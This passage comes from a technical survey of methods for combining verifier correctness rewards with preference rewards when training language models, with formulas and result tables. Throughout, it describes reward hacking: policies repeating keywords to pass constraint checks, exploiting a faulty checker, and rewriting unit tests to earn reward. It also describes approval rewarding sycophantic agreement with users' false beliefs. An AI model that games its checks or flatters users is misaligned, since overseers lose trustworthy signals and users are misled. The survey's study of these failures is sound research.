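For a 3-billion-parameter model the gains over ordinary group normalisation were smaller, at 1.7 points of accuracy and 0.6 points of format.

The 0% is striking because dropping the division would also stop v from cancelling in all-wrong groups. The cancellation may have helped here, because when all the answers to a prompt scored equally on correctness, the division gave the small format reward its full effect, and the policy could learn the format from those prompts. A developer may want this effect for a format reward but not for an approval reward.

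In the mathematics experiments, one reward was for a correct final answer and the other for staying within 4,000 tokens. These are the accuracies on AIME, a difficult competition for school students:

| Model | Before training | Ordinary sum | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |

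GDPO beat the ordinary sum for all three models, and fewer of its answers exceeded the limit. But it did not fully restore the accuracy the models had before training, when most of their AIME answers were longer than 4,000 tokens. On the easier benchmarks the two methods were close, and the ordinary sum was sometimes slightly ahead. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a difference of two or three points is weak evidence.

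### Paying the second reward only for correct answers

During the mathematics training, the policies learned to satisfy the length limit within about 100 steps, and their correctness dropped as they did. Liu and colleagues tried the obvious response with the 7-billion-parameter model, giving length a smaller weight while keeping the correctness weight at 1. They also tried a conditioned reward, which gives credit for a short answer only if the answer is correct.

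| Length reward, under GDPO | AIME accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Weight 1 | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Weight 0.75 | 54.4% | 1.5% |
| Weight 0.5 | 53.8% | 0.8% |
| Weight 0.25 | 54.7% | 3.9% |
| Weight 1, correct answers only | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| Weight 0.25, correct answers only | 57.7% | 32.8% |

Cutting the weight to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed the model's behaviour. The conditioned reward raised accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the model's initial 55.4%, but it also raised the share of answers over the length limit from 0.2% to 12.3%. With ordinary normalisation of the sum, the conditioned reward reached only 53.3% accuracy, and 29.2% of answers were too long.

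Liu and colleagues attribute the weak effect of the weights to one reward being easier to earn than the other, since a policy can always shorten its answer, even to a problem it cannot solve. A smaller weight on the length reward makes a short wrong answer earn less, but it still earns more than a long wrong one. Under the condition that only correct answers receive the length reward, both earn nothing.

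The condition also removes the all-wrong problem. If no answer in a group is correct, none can earn the second reward, so all the totals are zero and the policy does not change.

If approval is the second reward and is added only to correct answers, it has to be zero or positive. Reward models often return negative scores, and adding a score of −14.5 to a correct answer and nothing to a wrong one would penalise the model for being right. Converting the score into a bonus between 0 and 1 avoids this. A further step is to rank correct and incorrect answers separately, so that approval never lifts an answer from one group above an answer from the other.

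### From length and format to human taste

The second reward in these experiments measured format or length rather than human preference. The algebra applies to any reward, so with a preference reward the weights still cancel, and a correct answer that people dislike can still tie with a wrong answer that they like. The gains may differ in size.

GDPO was designed to solve the problem of identical totals, which are common when rewards are 0 or 1. Reward-model scores can take almost any value, so two answers seldom have the same total, which is one reason to expect less from GDPO here.

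On the other hand, the all-wrong problem is probably worse with approval than with length. Once every answer in a group is short enough, they all get the same length reward, which then stops affecting the update. Approval scores almost never tie, and a policy can keep raising them throughout training. A program can also measure length exactly, whereas an approval score is only an estimate.

### Does separate normalisation fix the all-wrong case?

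Only in part. When all the answers are wrong, GDPO gives each one a normalised correctness of zero, which leaves

advantage = v × (aᵢ − ā) / s

The weight no longer cancels within the group, so setting v to 0.1 reduces the push from approval to a tenth. But approval still determines the direction of the update by itself, and the final division across the batch restores some of its strength. Let f be the share of prompts in the batch that have both correct and wrong answers. If the two rewards are uncorrelated and approval varies on every prompt, the typical advantage in an all-wrong group is

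v / √(f × w² + v²)

compared with 1 under ordinary group normalisation. With w = 1 and v = 0.1, this is 0.14 when half the prompts are mixed, 0.30 when a tenth are and 1 when none are. A batch of very hard questions would therefore bring the whole problem back. With equal weights, as in Liu and colleagues' main experiments, it is 0.82 even when half the prompts are mixed.

Their training settings would not have removed these groups either, because they filter out only groups whose totals are all the same. A group of wrong answers, some short and some long, has different totals.

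Hu and colleagues also normalise their two rewards separately, but they still had to discard prompts with no correct answers. Without their filter, training improved more slowly and then collapsed. The filter also removed prompts whose answers were all about equally fast, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of requiring a correct answer. Prompts with only wrong answers provide no training signal when the verifier is the only source of reward, so discarding them loses nothing compared with that setup.

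*CoRPO* (2025) describes another possible remedy, which changes the baseline that training subtracts from each reward. Instead of always using the group mean, it uses the larger of that mean and the lowest reward that counts as correct, so no wrong answer can get a positive advantage. In the earlier all-wrong group, with w = 1, v = 0.1 and a baseline of 1, the advantages would run from −0.98 to −0.91. Training would penalize every sampled answer almost equally, shifting probability towards answers the policy had not tried. The method was designed for training models to judge pairs of answers, so using it with approval is an extrapolation.

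### Giving each reward to the words that earned it

All the methods so far give one advantage to a whole answer, so all its tokens become more or less likely together. If raters like a clear explanation that contains one wrong number, the approval reward makes the wrong number more likely along with the rest.

*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps GDPO's separate normalisation and also distributes each reward within the answer by estimating which tokens it depends on. Each verifier checks the answer against some information, such as a required format, an error message or a reference answer. The method feeds the finished answer back through the policy twice, once with all the verifiers' information in the prompt and once with one verifier's information left out. It then measures how much the policy's predictions at each token differ between the two runs.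 A large difference means the token is relevant to the verifier whose information was left out.

The advantage from that reward is then multiplied, token by token, by

(1 − m) + m × relevance / average relevance

where m is the share of the advantage that follows relevance. If m is 0.5, a token four times as relevant as the average gets 2.5 times the usual advantage, and an irrelevant token gets half. The multipliers average 1 over the answer, so the total credit stays the same. This means that the method cannot fix the all-wrong case, since it only moves an approval-led update around within each answer.

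In one of Zhai and colleagues' examples, a database query has the right format and runs without errors, but uses "at least 30" where the question required "more than 30". Their method assigns the credit for format to the tags around the query and most of the penalty for the wrong result to the faulty comparison.

The improvements over GDPO were modest. On database queries, average accuracy rose from 67.3% to 68.6% for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 71.6% to 73.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model. On instruction following, the averages rose by 1.2 points for one model and 0.7 for another.

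All of these rewards came from verifiers. A preference label has no reference answer or error message to leave out of the prompt, because nobody recorded why the rater made that choice. If developers had those reasons, the method might let a policy keep a clear structure that raters liked while unlearning the false claim inside it. It would help less with sycophancy, because when raters like an answer for endorsing their mistaken belief, their approval and the correctness penalty apply to the same words.

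### Experiments with real preference scores

*Tulu 3* (2024) reports the most direct test of the weighted sum. It compares PPO training on a verifier's reward alone with training on that reward plus a reward model's score, using GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The verifier alone gave better results on GSM8K, and adding the reward model made performance noisier, especially the average over other benchmarks. The paper advises against using the reward model's scores in this way. School arithmetic is an unfavourable case for preferences, though, because the quality of an answer depends almost entirely on whether it is right.

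In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) had more success using a sum to choose between answers. They added scores from two checks to the score from ArmoRM, a reward model trained on human preferences. For factual accuracy, a language model finds the claims on which two answers differ, gathers evidence about them and scores each answer. For instructions such as a word limit, a language model writes a short program that tests whether the answer complies. Another component selects the checks each request needs, and every score in the sum has a weight of 1.

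Peng and colleagues measured how often each system picked the better of two answers. ArmoRM alone averaged 56.5% over three benchmarks, and the combined system, with GPT-4o mini running the checks, averaged 72.5%. On the hard part of one benchmark, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, the score rose from 34.6% to 60.2%. The improvement came from the checking itself. When the researchers replaced the factual check with a single score from the same language model, accuracy on that benchmark fell from 73.1% to 54.0%.

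They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the results. For each of 20,000 requests, the model wrote eight answers, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a training pair. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a model to favour the better answer in each pair without a separate round of reinforcement learning. In this experiment, the combined system used small open models for its checks.

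| Scores used to build the pairs | TriviaQA (facts) | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | IFEval (instructions) | MT-Bench (judged quality, out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 54.8 | 39.5 | 43.3 | 5.2 |
| ArmoRM only | 51.6 | 44.4 | 52.7 | 6.0 |
| ArmoRM plus checks | 55.3 | 48.5 | 58.2 | 6.1 |

Training on preferences alone made the model worse at recalling facts, and adding the checks reversed the loss without lowering judged quality. This is the best evidence here that a plain sum can work with human preferences. The result was less clear when Peng and colleagues built the pairs from other models' answers. Factual recall again improved relative to ArmoRM alone, from 52.5 to 55.1, but TruthfulQA scores and judged quality fell slightly.

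DPO avoids group normalisation but has its own version of the all-wrong problem. If all eight answers are equally wrong, the reward model's scores alone determine the pair. Standard DPO ignores the size of the difference in scores, so this pair counts as much as a pair with one right and one wrong answer.

Preferences can also compensate for a verifier's weaknesses. In Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, the verifier checks whether an answer meets constraints, such as including a keyword five times, but not whether the answer is good. A model trained with this verifier responded to a mathematics problem by repeating the required keywords. The researchers therefore used a preference reward model to adjust the reward of any answer that earned something from the verifier. The answer gained 1 point if the preference model scored it above a threshold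 and lost 0.5 points otherwise.

| Training | Constraints seen in training (IFEval) | New constraints (IFBench) | Judged preference (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Verifier only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Verifier plus preference bonus | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The bonus recovered most of the lost preference score but erased about three-quarters of the gain on new constraints. Its size may be part of the reason. If each constraint is worth 1 point, an answer that meets two of three constraints and passes the preference threshold scores 3, while one that meets all three but misses the threshold scores 2.5. The condition prevents the bonus from raising the score of an answer that meets no constraints, but it still allows a partly correct answer to outscore a fully correct one.

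A fixed threshold also ignores differences between prompts. In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026) describe the same kind of failure in a Russian-language assistant they were building for a company. When asked for an acrostic that answered a question about allergies, their model wrote only the required initial letters. They kept Pyatkin and colleagues' bonus but set the threshold for each prompt at the average reward-model score of eight answers by a stronger model. Their model followed instructions better with these thresholds than with thresholds based on reference answers or on its own earlier answers.

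The size of the bonus can matter little. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) trained five model configurations on constraint checks alone. Average constraint satisfaction rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, but a language-model judge's rating of the answers fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. They then added a small bonus for answers that passed at least one check and were, according to the starting model, plausible but not suspiciously predictable replies to the request without its constraints. With the bonus, constraint satisfaction rose less, to 34.6%, but the quality rating was 4.6.

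In a test on one of the models, bonuses from 0.001 to 1 all improved constraint satisfaction while preserving quality. This may be because, as derived above, group normalisation gives even a tiny bonus its full effect when all the answers in a group get the same reward from the verifier. The size of the bonus mattered much less than what it rewarded. When Yoon and colleagues gave larger bonuses for more predictable text, still only to answers that passed a check, the same model's answers grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, much of it repetition, and their quality rating fell from 4.0 to 1.9.

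## Letting preference decide only after correctness is settled

Gating replaces the trade-off between the two rewards with an order of priority. Every correct answer ranks above every wrong one, and approval decides only between answers that are equally correct. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order because dictionaries sort words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match. *SPA* (2025) uses such an order to put harmlessness before helpfulness. The paper argues that fully training a model for the first goal before starting on the second isn't feasible, so its method applies the priority when it builds preference pairs.

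The conditioned length reward described earlier was a gate that gave no reward to wrong answers. Other gates also rank the wrong answers, which can be harmful when the second reward is approval.

### Separate reward ranges for correct and wrong answers

Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, introduced HERO (Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization), which ranks answers of both kinds. For each prompt, the policy writes several answers. A rule-based verifier accepts or rejects each one, and a reward model scores them all. HERO then rescales the scores separately for the accepted and the rejected answers:

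rejected answer: reward = −α + 2α × position

accepted answer: reward = 1 − β + 2β × position

position = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

The lowest and highest scores come from answers with the same verdict, so the position runs from 0 to 1. For easily checked problems, Tao and colleagues set α and β to 0.05. Rejected answers then get rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and accepted answers get rewards between 0.95 and 1.05. Using approval as the score gives the following results for the four answers from the earlier example.

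| Answer | Approval | HERO reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and plain | 0.4 | 0.95 | +0.90 |
| Correct and fluent | 0.8 | 1.05 | +1.09 |
| Wrong and fluent | 0.9 | 0.05 | −0.90 |
| Wrong and plain | 0.2 | −0.05 | −1.09 |

The wrong but fluent answer had an advantage of +1.14 when approval was the only reward. Under HERO, no level of approval can lift it above a correct answer if α + β is less than 1. However, HERO's rewards don't reflect the size of the differences in approval, so two correct answers with approvals of 0.80 and 0.81 would also get 0.95 and 1.05.

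HERO also gives each prompt a weight that grows with the spread of the reward model's scores for that prompt. In the paper's main description, the weight ranges from 0.5 to 2. Tao and colleagues reason that a wide spread marks a difficult prompt from which the policy can learn more. But the published formula multiplies the reward of every answer to a prompt by the same weight, and dividing by the group's standard deviation during normalisation would cancel it. The weight affects training only if the code applies it after normalisation or skips that division. Tao and colleagues call the step "advantage reweighting", which suggests that the weight is applied after normalisation.

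### Results on mathematics

Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with HERO and with each of its two components alone. Each run used 2,000 problems that were all easy to check, all hard to check, or half of each. The first figure in each table cell is the average percentage correct on four benchmarks that a program can mark. The second is the average on two hard-to-check benchmarks, where GPT-4o compared the answers with a reference.

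| Training problems | Reward model only | Verifier only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily checked | 56.4 / 54.6 | 58.3 / 57.1 | 62.0 / 66.3 |
| Hard to check | 55.1 / 53.7 | 47.4 / 54.2 | 56.8 / 56.5 |
| Half of each | 55.1 / 54.0 | 56.1 / 58.9 | 58.8 / 64.1 |

Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 48.2 and 47.1. HERO did best in every row, and its largest gain was on hard-to-check tests after training on easily checked problems. Training on hard-to-check problems with the verifier alone left the model slightly worse on the checkable tests than before.

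Much of the largest gain comes from HardVerify-Math, a test of 250 problems on which HERO scored 73.2 and the verifier alone scored 61.0. The model answered each problem once, so each score has a standard error of about 3 points. The 12-point lead is unlikely to be sampling noise, but some of the smaller leads could be. With a weaker model, OctoThinker-8B, trained on easily checked problems, HERO's averages were only about 2 points above the best alternative, and HERO came last of the three methods on HardVerify-Math.

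Tao and colleagues also tested HERO's components, using Qwen3-4B and the easily checked problems. The last column of this table appears to cover only HardVerify-Math, since the 73.2 listed for HERO matches its score on that test.

| Reward | Checkable tests | Hard-to-check test |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, correctness weight 0.1 | 57.6 | 60.2 |
| Weighted sum, correctness weight 0.5 | 58.7 | 61.4 |
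| Weighted sum, correctness weight 0.9 | 55.9 | 60.4 |
| HERO, ranking only the rejected answers | 61.4 | 68.4 |
| HERO without prompt weights | 60.8 | 69.4 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 73.2 |
| HERO with a 72-billion-parameter reward model | 62.8 | 71.4 |

The best weighted sum did about as well as the verifier alone. The fairest comparison is with HERO without prompt weights, because the sums had none either. That version of HERO still leads by 2 points on the checkable tests and 8 on the other. The scale of the reward-model scores may explain why the sum did poorly even with a correctness weight of 0.9. In one of the paper's training runs, the average reward-model score rose above 30. If the sums used raw scores, a reward-model lead of more than 9 points would outweigh correctness even at that weight.

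Ranking the rejected answers helped more than ranking the accepted ones. With every accepted answer fixed at 1, the model scored 61.4 and 68.4. Tao and colleagues compare these with scores of 59.4 and 62.2, apparently from ranking only the accepted answers. A reward model ten times larger made little difference.

The verifier also protects against a collapse in accuracy that the averages don't show. When Tao and colleagues trained on hard-to-check problems with the reward model alone, the average score it gave rose from below 5 to above 30 in the first 100 steps. But accuracy on MATH500, one of the checkable benchmarks, was about 75% at step 50, below 20% at step 100 and close to zero at step 150. The 55.1 in the first table must therefore come from before the collapse or from another run. Training on easily checked problems with the same reward model caused no collapse.

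### Why ranking the rejected answers helped

HERO's reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, was trained on math problems with checkable answers. It estimates whether a solution is correct, so HERO combines two tests of correctness, a strict verifier and a more lenient reward model. In groups where the verifier accepted some answers and rejected others, the median probability that the reward model scored a random accepted answer above a random rejected one was 92%, though in about one group in seven it did little better than chance.

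Estimating the correctness of rejected answers is useful because many of them are right. Tao and colleagues ran several checkers on 750 answers to the HardVerify-Math problems. The published accuracies imply that about 51.5% of the answers were correct, which is enough to calculate the last column.

| Checker | Correct answers accepted (recall) | Wrong answers accepted (false positive rate) | Share of rejected answers that were correct |
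|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 10.1% | 0.3% | 49% |
| Math-Verify library | 38.6% | 1.6% | 40% |
| Fuller rule | 68.4% | 0.0% | 25% |
| Language model trained as a verifier | 49.5% | 6.3% | 36% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, accepting scores of 1 or more | 91.7% | 46.4% | 14% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, accepting scores of 7 or more | 62.4% | 18.1% | 33% |

Even with the best rule, a quarter of the rejected answers were correct. A mathematical reward model can score those answers above the wrong ones, which probably explains much of HERO's advantage. The reward model would be a poor replacement for the rule, because at the loosest threshold it accepted nearly half of the wrong answers.

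These rates depend heavily on the problems. People selected half of the questions in HardVerify-Math because checkers tend to reject correct answers to them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that rule-based checkers accept 86 to 93% of correct answers to ordinary mathematics problems, but only 35 to 58% on general science questions. It also cites a false positive rate of only 2.0% for AceMath-7B-RM on other data, where researchers made the wrong answers by corrupting correct ones. The model rejected 39.2% of the correct answers in that data.

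### Replacing the mathematics model with a taste model

If a developer keeps HERO's formula but uses a reward model fitted to raters' preferences, the gate still works as intended when the group contains a correct answer. When every answer is wrong, HERO ranks them by approval, and group normalisation cancels α just as it cancelled the weight v in the sum. HERO was designed to draw a training signal from such groups, but with a preference model that signal rewards fluent wrong answers.

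The prompt weights could make this worse. If the wrong answers differ a lot in polish, their approval scores have a wide spread, and HERO gives the prompt extra weight.

A reward model can score wrong answers above correct ones even on school arithmetic. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) found that one model's scores for correct and incorrect answers overlapped substantially. Even a perfectly accurate ranking of wrong answers has risks. According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), if a task has two requirements and one is much easier at first, credit for partial correctness can leave the policy stuck on the easy one. In that case, rewarding only complete success can teach both faster.

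The simplest fix is to set α to zero, so that all rejected answers tie and approval ranks only the accepted ones. This gives up the part of HERO that helped most, but that benefit depended on a reward model that could recognise correct mathematics, and a taste model would probably not have provided it.

Another option is to limit the updates directly. In *From Absolute to Relative*, Niu, He and colleagues (2026) sort answers by correctness, then by length, then by a reward model's ranking. A correct answer can still receive a negative advantage if it ranks low in a strong group, so they set a floor on the advantage of a correct answer and a ceiling on that of a wrong one. A ceiling of zero would stop training from directly reinforcing any wrong answer, but training would still push hardest against the wrong answers that people like least.

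*Function-Structured Reinforcement Learning with Executable Verifiers for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) points out the same gap between rewards and updates. Its weights guarantee that a correct answer in a valid format has a higher total reward than any incorrect answer, but they don't guarantee the order of the advantages after normalisation.

### When the verifier accepts a wrong answer

A gate relies on the verifier to decide which answers are correct, so the verifier's mistakes carry over into the reward. If the verifier in the four-answer example also accepts the wrong but fluent answer, HERO gives a reward of 0.95 to the correct and plain answer, 1.03 to the correct and fluent one, and 1.05 to the wrong one. The verifier alone would have given all three the same reward. Adding a preference score behind a gate can therefore reward an occasional false acceptance more than a correct answer,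 which trains the policy to produce more such errors.

The opposite mistake is also harmful, though less so. If the verifier rejects the correct but plain answer, that answer drops into the lower range, where the better-liked wrong answer ranks above it.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that a reward error's predictability matters more than its frequency. In one study they cite, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and the model still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, versus 75.9% without the reversals. In another, the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6% as the policy learned to include it. The reversed rewards gave the policy no pattern to exploit. If preference rewards apply only to answers that pass the checker, wrongly accepted answers that share a style people like would earn those rewards too, giving the policy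 a second reason to produce them.

Static tests of a verifier can be misleading. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that rule-based checkers rejected more correct answers as policies became stronger, while language-model verifiers were more accurate on fixed sets of answers but easier to exploit during training. It recommends using rules wherever they are accurate and adding a model to recover correct answers in domains where rules miss too many. Aggarwal and colleagues found that a strong model-based verifier mattered most when the training answers were hard to check by rule.

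Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) proved in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that when a verifier never rejects a correct answer, a developer cannot tell from the training record whether it has accepted wrong ones. The prompts, answers and verdicts would look the same either way, so no correction using only that record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also risking correct answers. They propose auditing some accepted answers for true correctness and using the results to adjust training. In their language-model experiment, correctness was falling while the verifier's reward rose, and the audits reversed the fall.

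Preference scores would add information that Moya and colleagues' record lacks. But they would help find errors only if raters could recognise them, and raters often can't recognise the errors that matter here.

### Multiplying the rewards

VARL (Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning), the method in *Right in the Right Way*, uses a product:

reward = correctness × estimated probability that a person wrote the answer

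A second model, the discriminator, supplies the probability. It learns to tell human demonstrations from the policy's answers, and it keeps training as the policy changes. As with the conditioned length reward, a wrong answer gets no reward. Because the discriminator learns from good demonstrations, raters don't have to choose which answers they prefer.

In bug fixing, VARL raised the share of programs that passed all their tests from 50% to 65%, while keeping edits about as small as those of human programmers. Training on the tests alone gave similar accuracy, but the model tended to rewrite whole functions. Adding the two rewards worked about as well as multiplying them on this task, probably because it is easy to reward small edits without encouraging wrong ones.

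The product mattered much more in a task with a flawed verifier. The model had to solve an arithmetic puzzle in one file and return a second file of tests unchanged, but it could earn the reward by rewriting the tests. The demonstrations came from another model, o4-mini, which cheated this way in 10% of them. VARL raised true accuracy from 20% to 60% with very little cheating. When training started from a model trained on the demonstrations, ordinary RLVR cheated more than 96% of the time at every KL penalty tested, while VARL cheated 1% of the time. Multiplying the two scores lets either one bring the reward close to zero, whereas adding them would let a cheating answer keep its point from the verifier even if the discriminator gave it nothing.

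Multiplying the two scores also weakens the priority of correctness. HERO keeps correct answers at least 0.9 points above wrong ones, but a product can reduce a correct answer's reward almost to zero. Suppose a group has two wrong answers, which score 0, and two correct ones with second scores of 0.1 and 0.9. Group normalisation gives the lower-scoring correct answer an advantage of −0.40, so training makes it less likely. If the second score measured approval, training could discourage a correct answer because it bluntly corrected a user's false belief.

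VARL's story-writing experiment had no correctness label. A language model compared each story with a human one, and its verdict served as the verifier, so the gate applied one judgment of taste before another. The win rate against human stories, as judged by a different model, rose from 2% to 22%. Training on the verdicts alone produced a slightly higher win rate, but over half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. With full stories as input, the discriminator relied on their length and made training unstable, so the researchers gave it summaries instead.

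A gate can also open gradually. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run that switched from a sum to a gate. The run scored correctness as F, from 0 to 1, and multiplied all the secondary rewards by F / (1 + e^−F). The multiplier is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 at F = 0.5 and 0.73 for a fully correct one. A completely wrong answer therefore gains nothing from style, but a partly correct answer can still use style to make up for lower correctness. An answer with F = 0.5 and a secondary reward of 1 gets 0.81 in total, just above the 0.80 for an answer with F = 0.8 and no secondary reward.

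### Vetoes and prompt-dependent gates

Developers of image models face a similar conflict, because people may vote for an attractive picture that ignores part of the request. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) fitted a preference model to about 5 million votes. When they trained an image generator with that model's score as the only reward, the reward kept rising while image quality levelled off and then declined.

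They found two recurring faults: garbled text that nobody had asked for, and photographic realism in pictures meant to look like illustrations. They built a detector for each fault and used it as a veto. If z is an image's normalised preference reward, a detected fault changes it to

min(z, 0)

If the detector finds the fault in an image, the image gets no credit for being liked but is still penalized if it is disliked. Passing the detector adds no reward, so the policy has less reason to learn tricks that satisfy it.

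The veto did much better than adding the detectors' verdicts as another reward. With Gemini as the judge, the model trained with the veto beat the original generator 63.5% of the time, compared with 52.6% for the model trained with the added reward. With another preference model as the judge, the rates were 57.1% and 41.9%. These results don't show that the detectors helped, because a model trained without them won 64.2% of the time. Ban and colleagues trained each configuration once and picked the best of five saved versions from each run.

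They also made some rewards depend on the prompt. One reward penalised unrequested additions, which is sensible for a minimalist diagram but not for a loosely described landscape. A language model labelled each prompt for strictness in advance, and the penalty applied only when the user seemed to want strict adherence. This raised the win rate from 60.5% to 64.2%. On 400 prompts, the language model's labels matched human labels 89.5% of the time.

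The remaining rewards were still added together, so a beautiful image that left out a requested object could score higher than a plainer one that included it. For text models, *CARE* (2026) describes a harsher veto, which sets the whole reward to zero if an answer breaks any hard constraint. Either veto could cancel the approval reward for an answer to a factual question when a detector finds that the answer endorses a falsehood. The policy would not earn extra reward when the detector finds nothing.

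### Questions that no verifier can settle

When a question has no verifier, a correctness gate can't separate the answers, so approval alone ranks them. Treating the missing label as a zero doesn't make HERO rely less on approval, because it then handles the answers as if they were all wrong.

In the earlier example of agreement with false beliefs, 40% of the prompts had a verifier, and a simple sum with a correctness weight of 1 left average agreement at 40%. Under HERO's rewards, an agreeing answer on the prompts with a verifier would score at least 0.9 points below a correction. With the same KL penalty, agreement on those prompts would fall to 0.3% or less, but the prompts without a verifier would keep the overall average at 39%. Once the verifier's reward is large enough, combining the signals better adds little, and checking more prompts would help far more.

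*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) extends checking to open-ended answers by comparing them with retrieved documents and assigning a pass-or-fail reward. The starting model, Qwen3-8B, had an incorrect-claim rate of 61.9% in long answers. Training on a language-model judge's general rating raised the rate to 65.4%, while training on the document check lowered it more than any other method the researchers tried.

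Requiring every claim to be correct tends to favour answers that make few claims. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of being right, an answer with 20 claims is entirely correct only 36% of the time, compared with 90% for an answer with two. Preference can reward useful detail only in answers that pass the check, so a detailed answer with one small error gets no credit for its detail. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) rewards factual precision, detail and relevance together, because a policy can otherwise raise its score by saying little or by adding true but irrelevant facts.

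Checklists of desirable features are a weaker substitute for a verifier. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training a model against such checklists made its answers more complete, but three language-model judges all rated the answers lower on every other dimension, including factual correctness. Items that checked that an answer had no medical errors or contradictions made up only 3.6% of the checklist by weight.

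When a verifier checks only part of a request, a strict gate puts that part ahead of everything else the request asked for. Yoon and colleagues asked DeepSeek V4 Pro a question and required exactly five numbers in the answer. Its reply, "No. 0 1 2 3 4," passed the check but scored 2.00 out of 10 for quality, compared with 9.33 when the question had no such constraint. A strict gate would rank that reply above a full explanation containing six numbers, however strongly people preferred the explanation.

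## Using each signal on its own tasks or in its own training stage

Methods that sum or gate the two signals score each answer twice. Many developers instead assign each prompt to one scorer. A program checks mathematics and code, a preference model scores open conversation, and both kinds of reward update the same parameters. A wrong solution to a mathematics problem then gets no reward for being likeable. In conversation, however, users may state mistaken beliefs with no reference answer, and no verifier checks the model's replies. Whether the finished model corrects those users depends partly on what carries over from one kind of training to the other.

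### How two kinds of prompt share an update

In a mixed batch, the training program samples several answers to each prompt, sends them to that prompt's scorer and normalises the scores within the group. This puts a verifier's 0s and 1s on the same scale as a reward model's unbounded scores, so the developer doesn't need a weight to convert between them. The balance between the two signals depends on how many prompts of each kind produce an update.

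That balance can differ from the mix the developer chose. Suppose a batch has 50 mathematics prompts and 50 conversations, and on 60% of the mathematics prompts the sampled answers are all correct or all wrong. Only 20 mathematics prompts then produce an update. Preference scores almost never tie, so nearly all 50 conversations produce an update, making up 71% of the prompts the policy learns from. Filtering out mathematics problems that are too easy or too hard restores the intended balance.

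The alternative is to train in stages, one kind of task at a time. Each stage can have its own settings, such as answer length, and slow checks don't delay fast ones. The danger is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task overwrites what the model learned from an earlier one.

### DeepSeek-R1: preferences at the end

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, describes an early example of separating the two signals by both task and training stage. The company first trained a trial model, R1-Zero, with rules that rewarded correct answers and the required format. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

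DeepSeek began training R1 by fine-tuning on thousands of conversational examples, then ran reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards. After another round of fine-tuning on reasoning and general material, it finished with 1,700 steps of mixed reinforcement learning. DeepSeek added the preference reward only in the last 400 steps because it found that training on it for longer could lead to reward hacking.

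| Test | After conversational examples | After rule-based training | After further fine-tuning | After mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| ArenaHard (judged quality) | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (judged quality) | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| C-SimpleQA (facts, in Chinese) | 58.8 | 64.2 | 66.9 | 63.7 |

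The mixed stage sharply raised judged quality without hurting performance in mathematics or programming. The largest loss on any published benchmark was 3.2 points, on Chinese factual questions.

The gain in judged quality is harder to interpret. The preferences behind the helpfulness reward came from another model, DeepSeek-V3, which compared each pair of answers four times using ArenaHard's prompt format. Some of the 17-point gain on ArenaHard may therefore come from learning to please that kind of judge. To reduce simpler biases, DeepSeek shuffled the order of the answers, discarded pairs with only a slight preference, and kept the preferred and rejected answers similar in length across the dataset.

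### Nemotron-Cascade: preferences first

Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, put preference training at the start. Their order at NVIDIA was preferences, checkable instructions, mathematics, competitive programming and software repair. The preference reward came from a 72-billion-parameter model fitted to 82,000 pairs, of which somewhat more than half came from human-annotated datasets. Rules checked the instructions and the mathematics, and test cases checked the competitive programming. These are the scores for their 14-billion-parameter model:

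| Test | Before reinforcement learning | After preferences | After instructions | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArenaHard (judged quality) | 76.9 | 93.1 | 90.2 | 89.5 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 69.8 | 56.2 | 81.3 | 81.9 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 81.1 | 81.8 | 82.3 | 83.3 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 63.1 | 72.3 | 72.7 | 74.6 |

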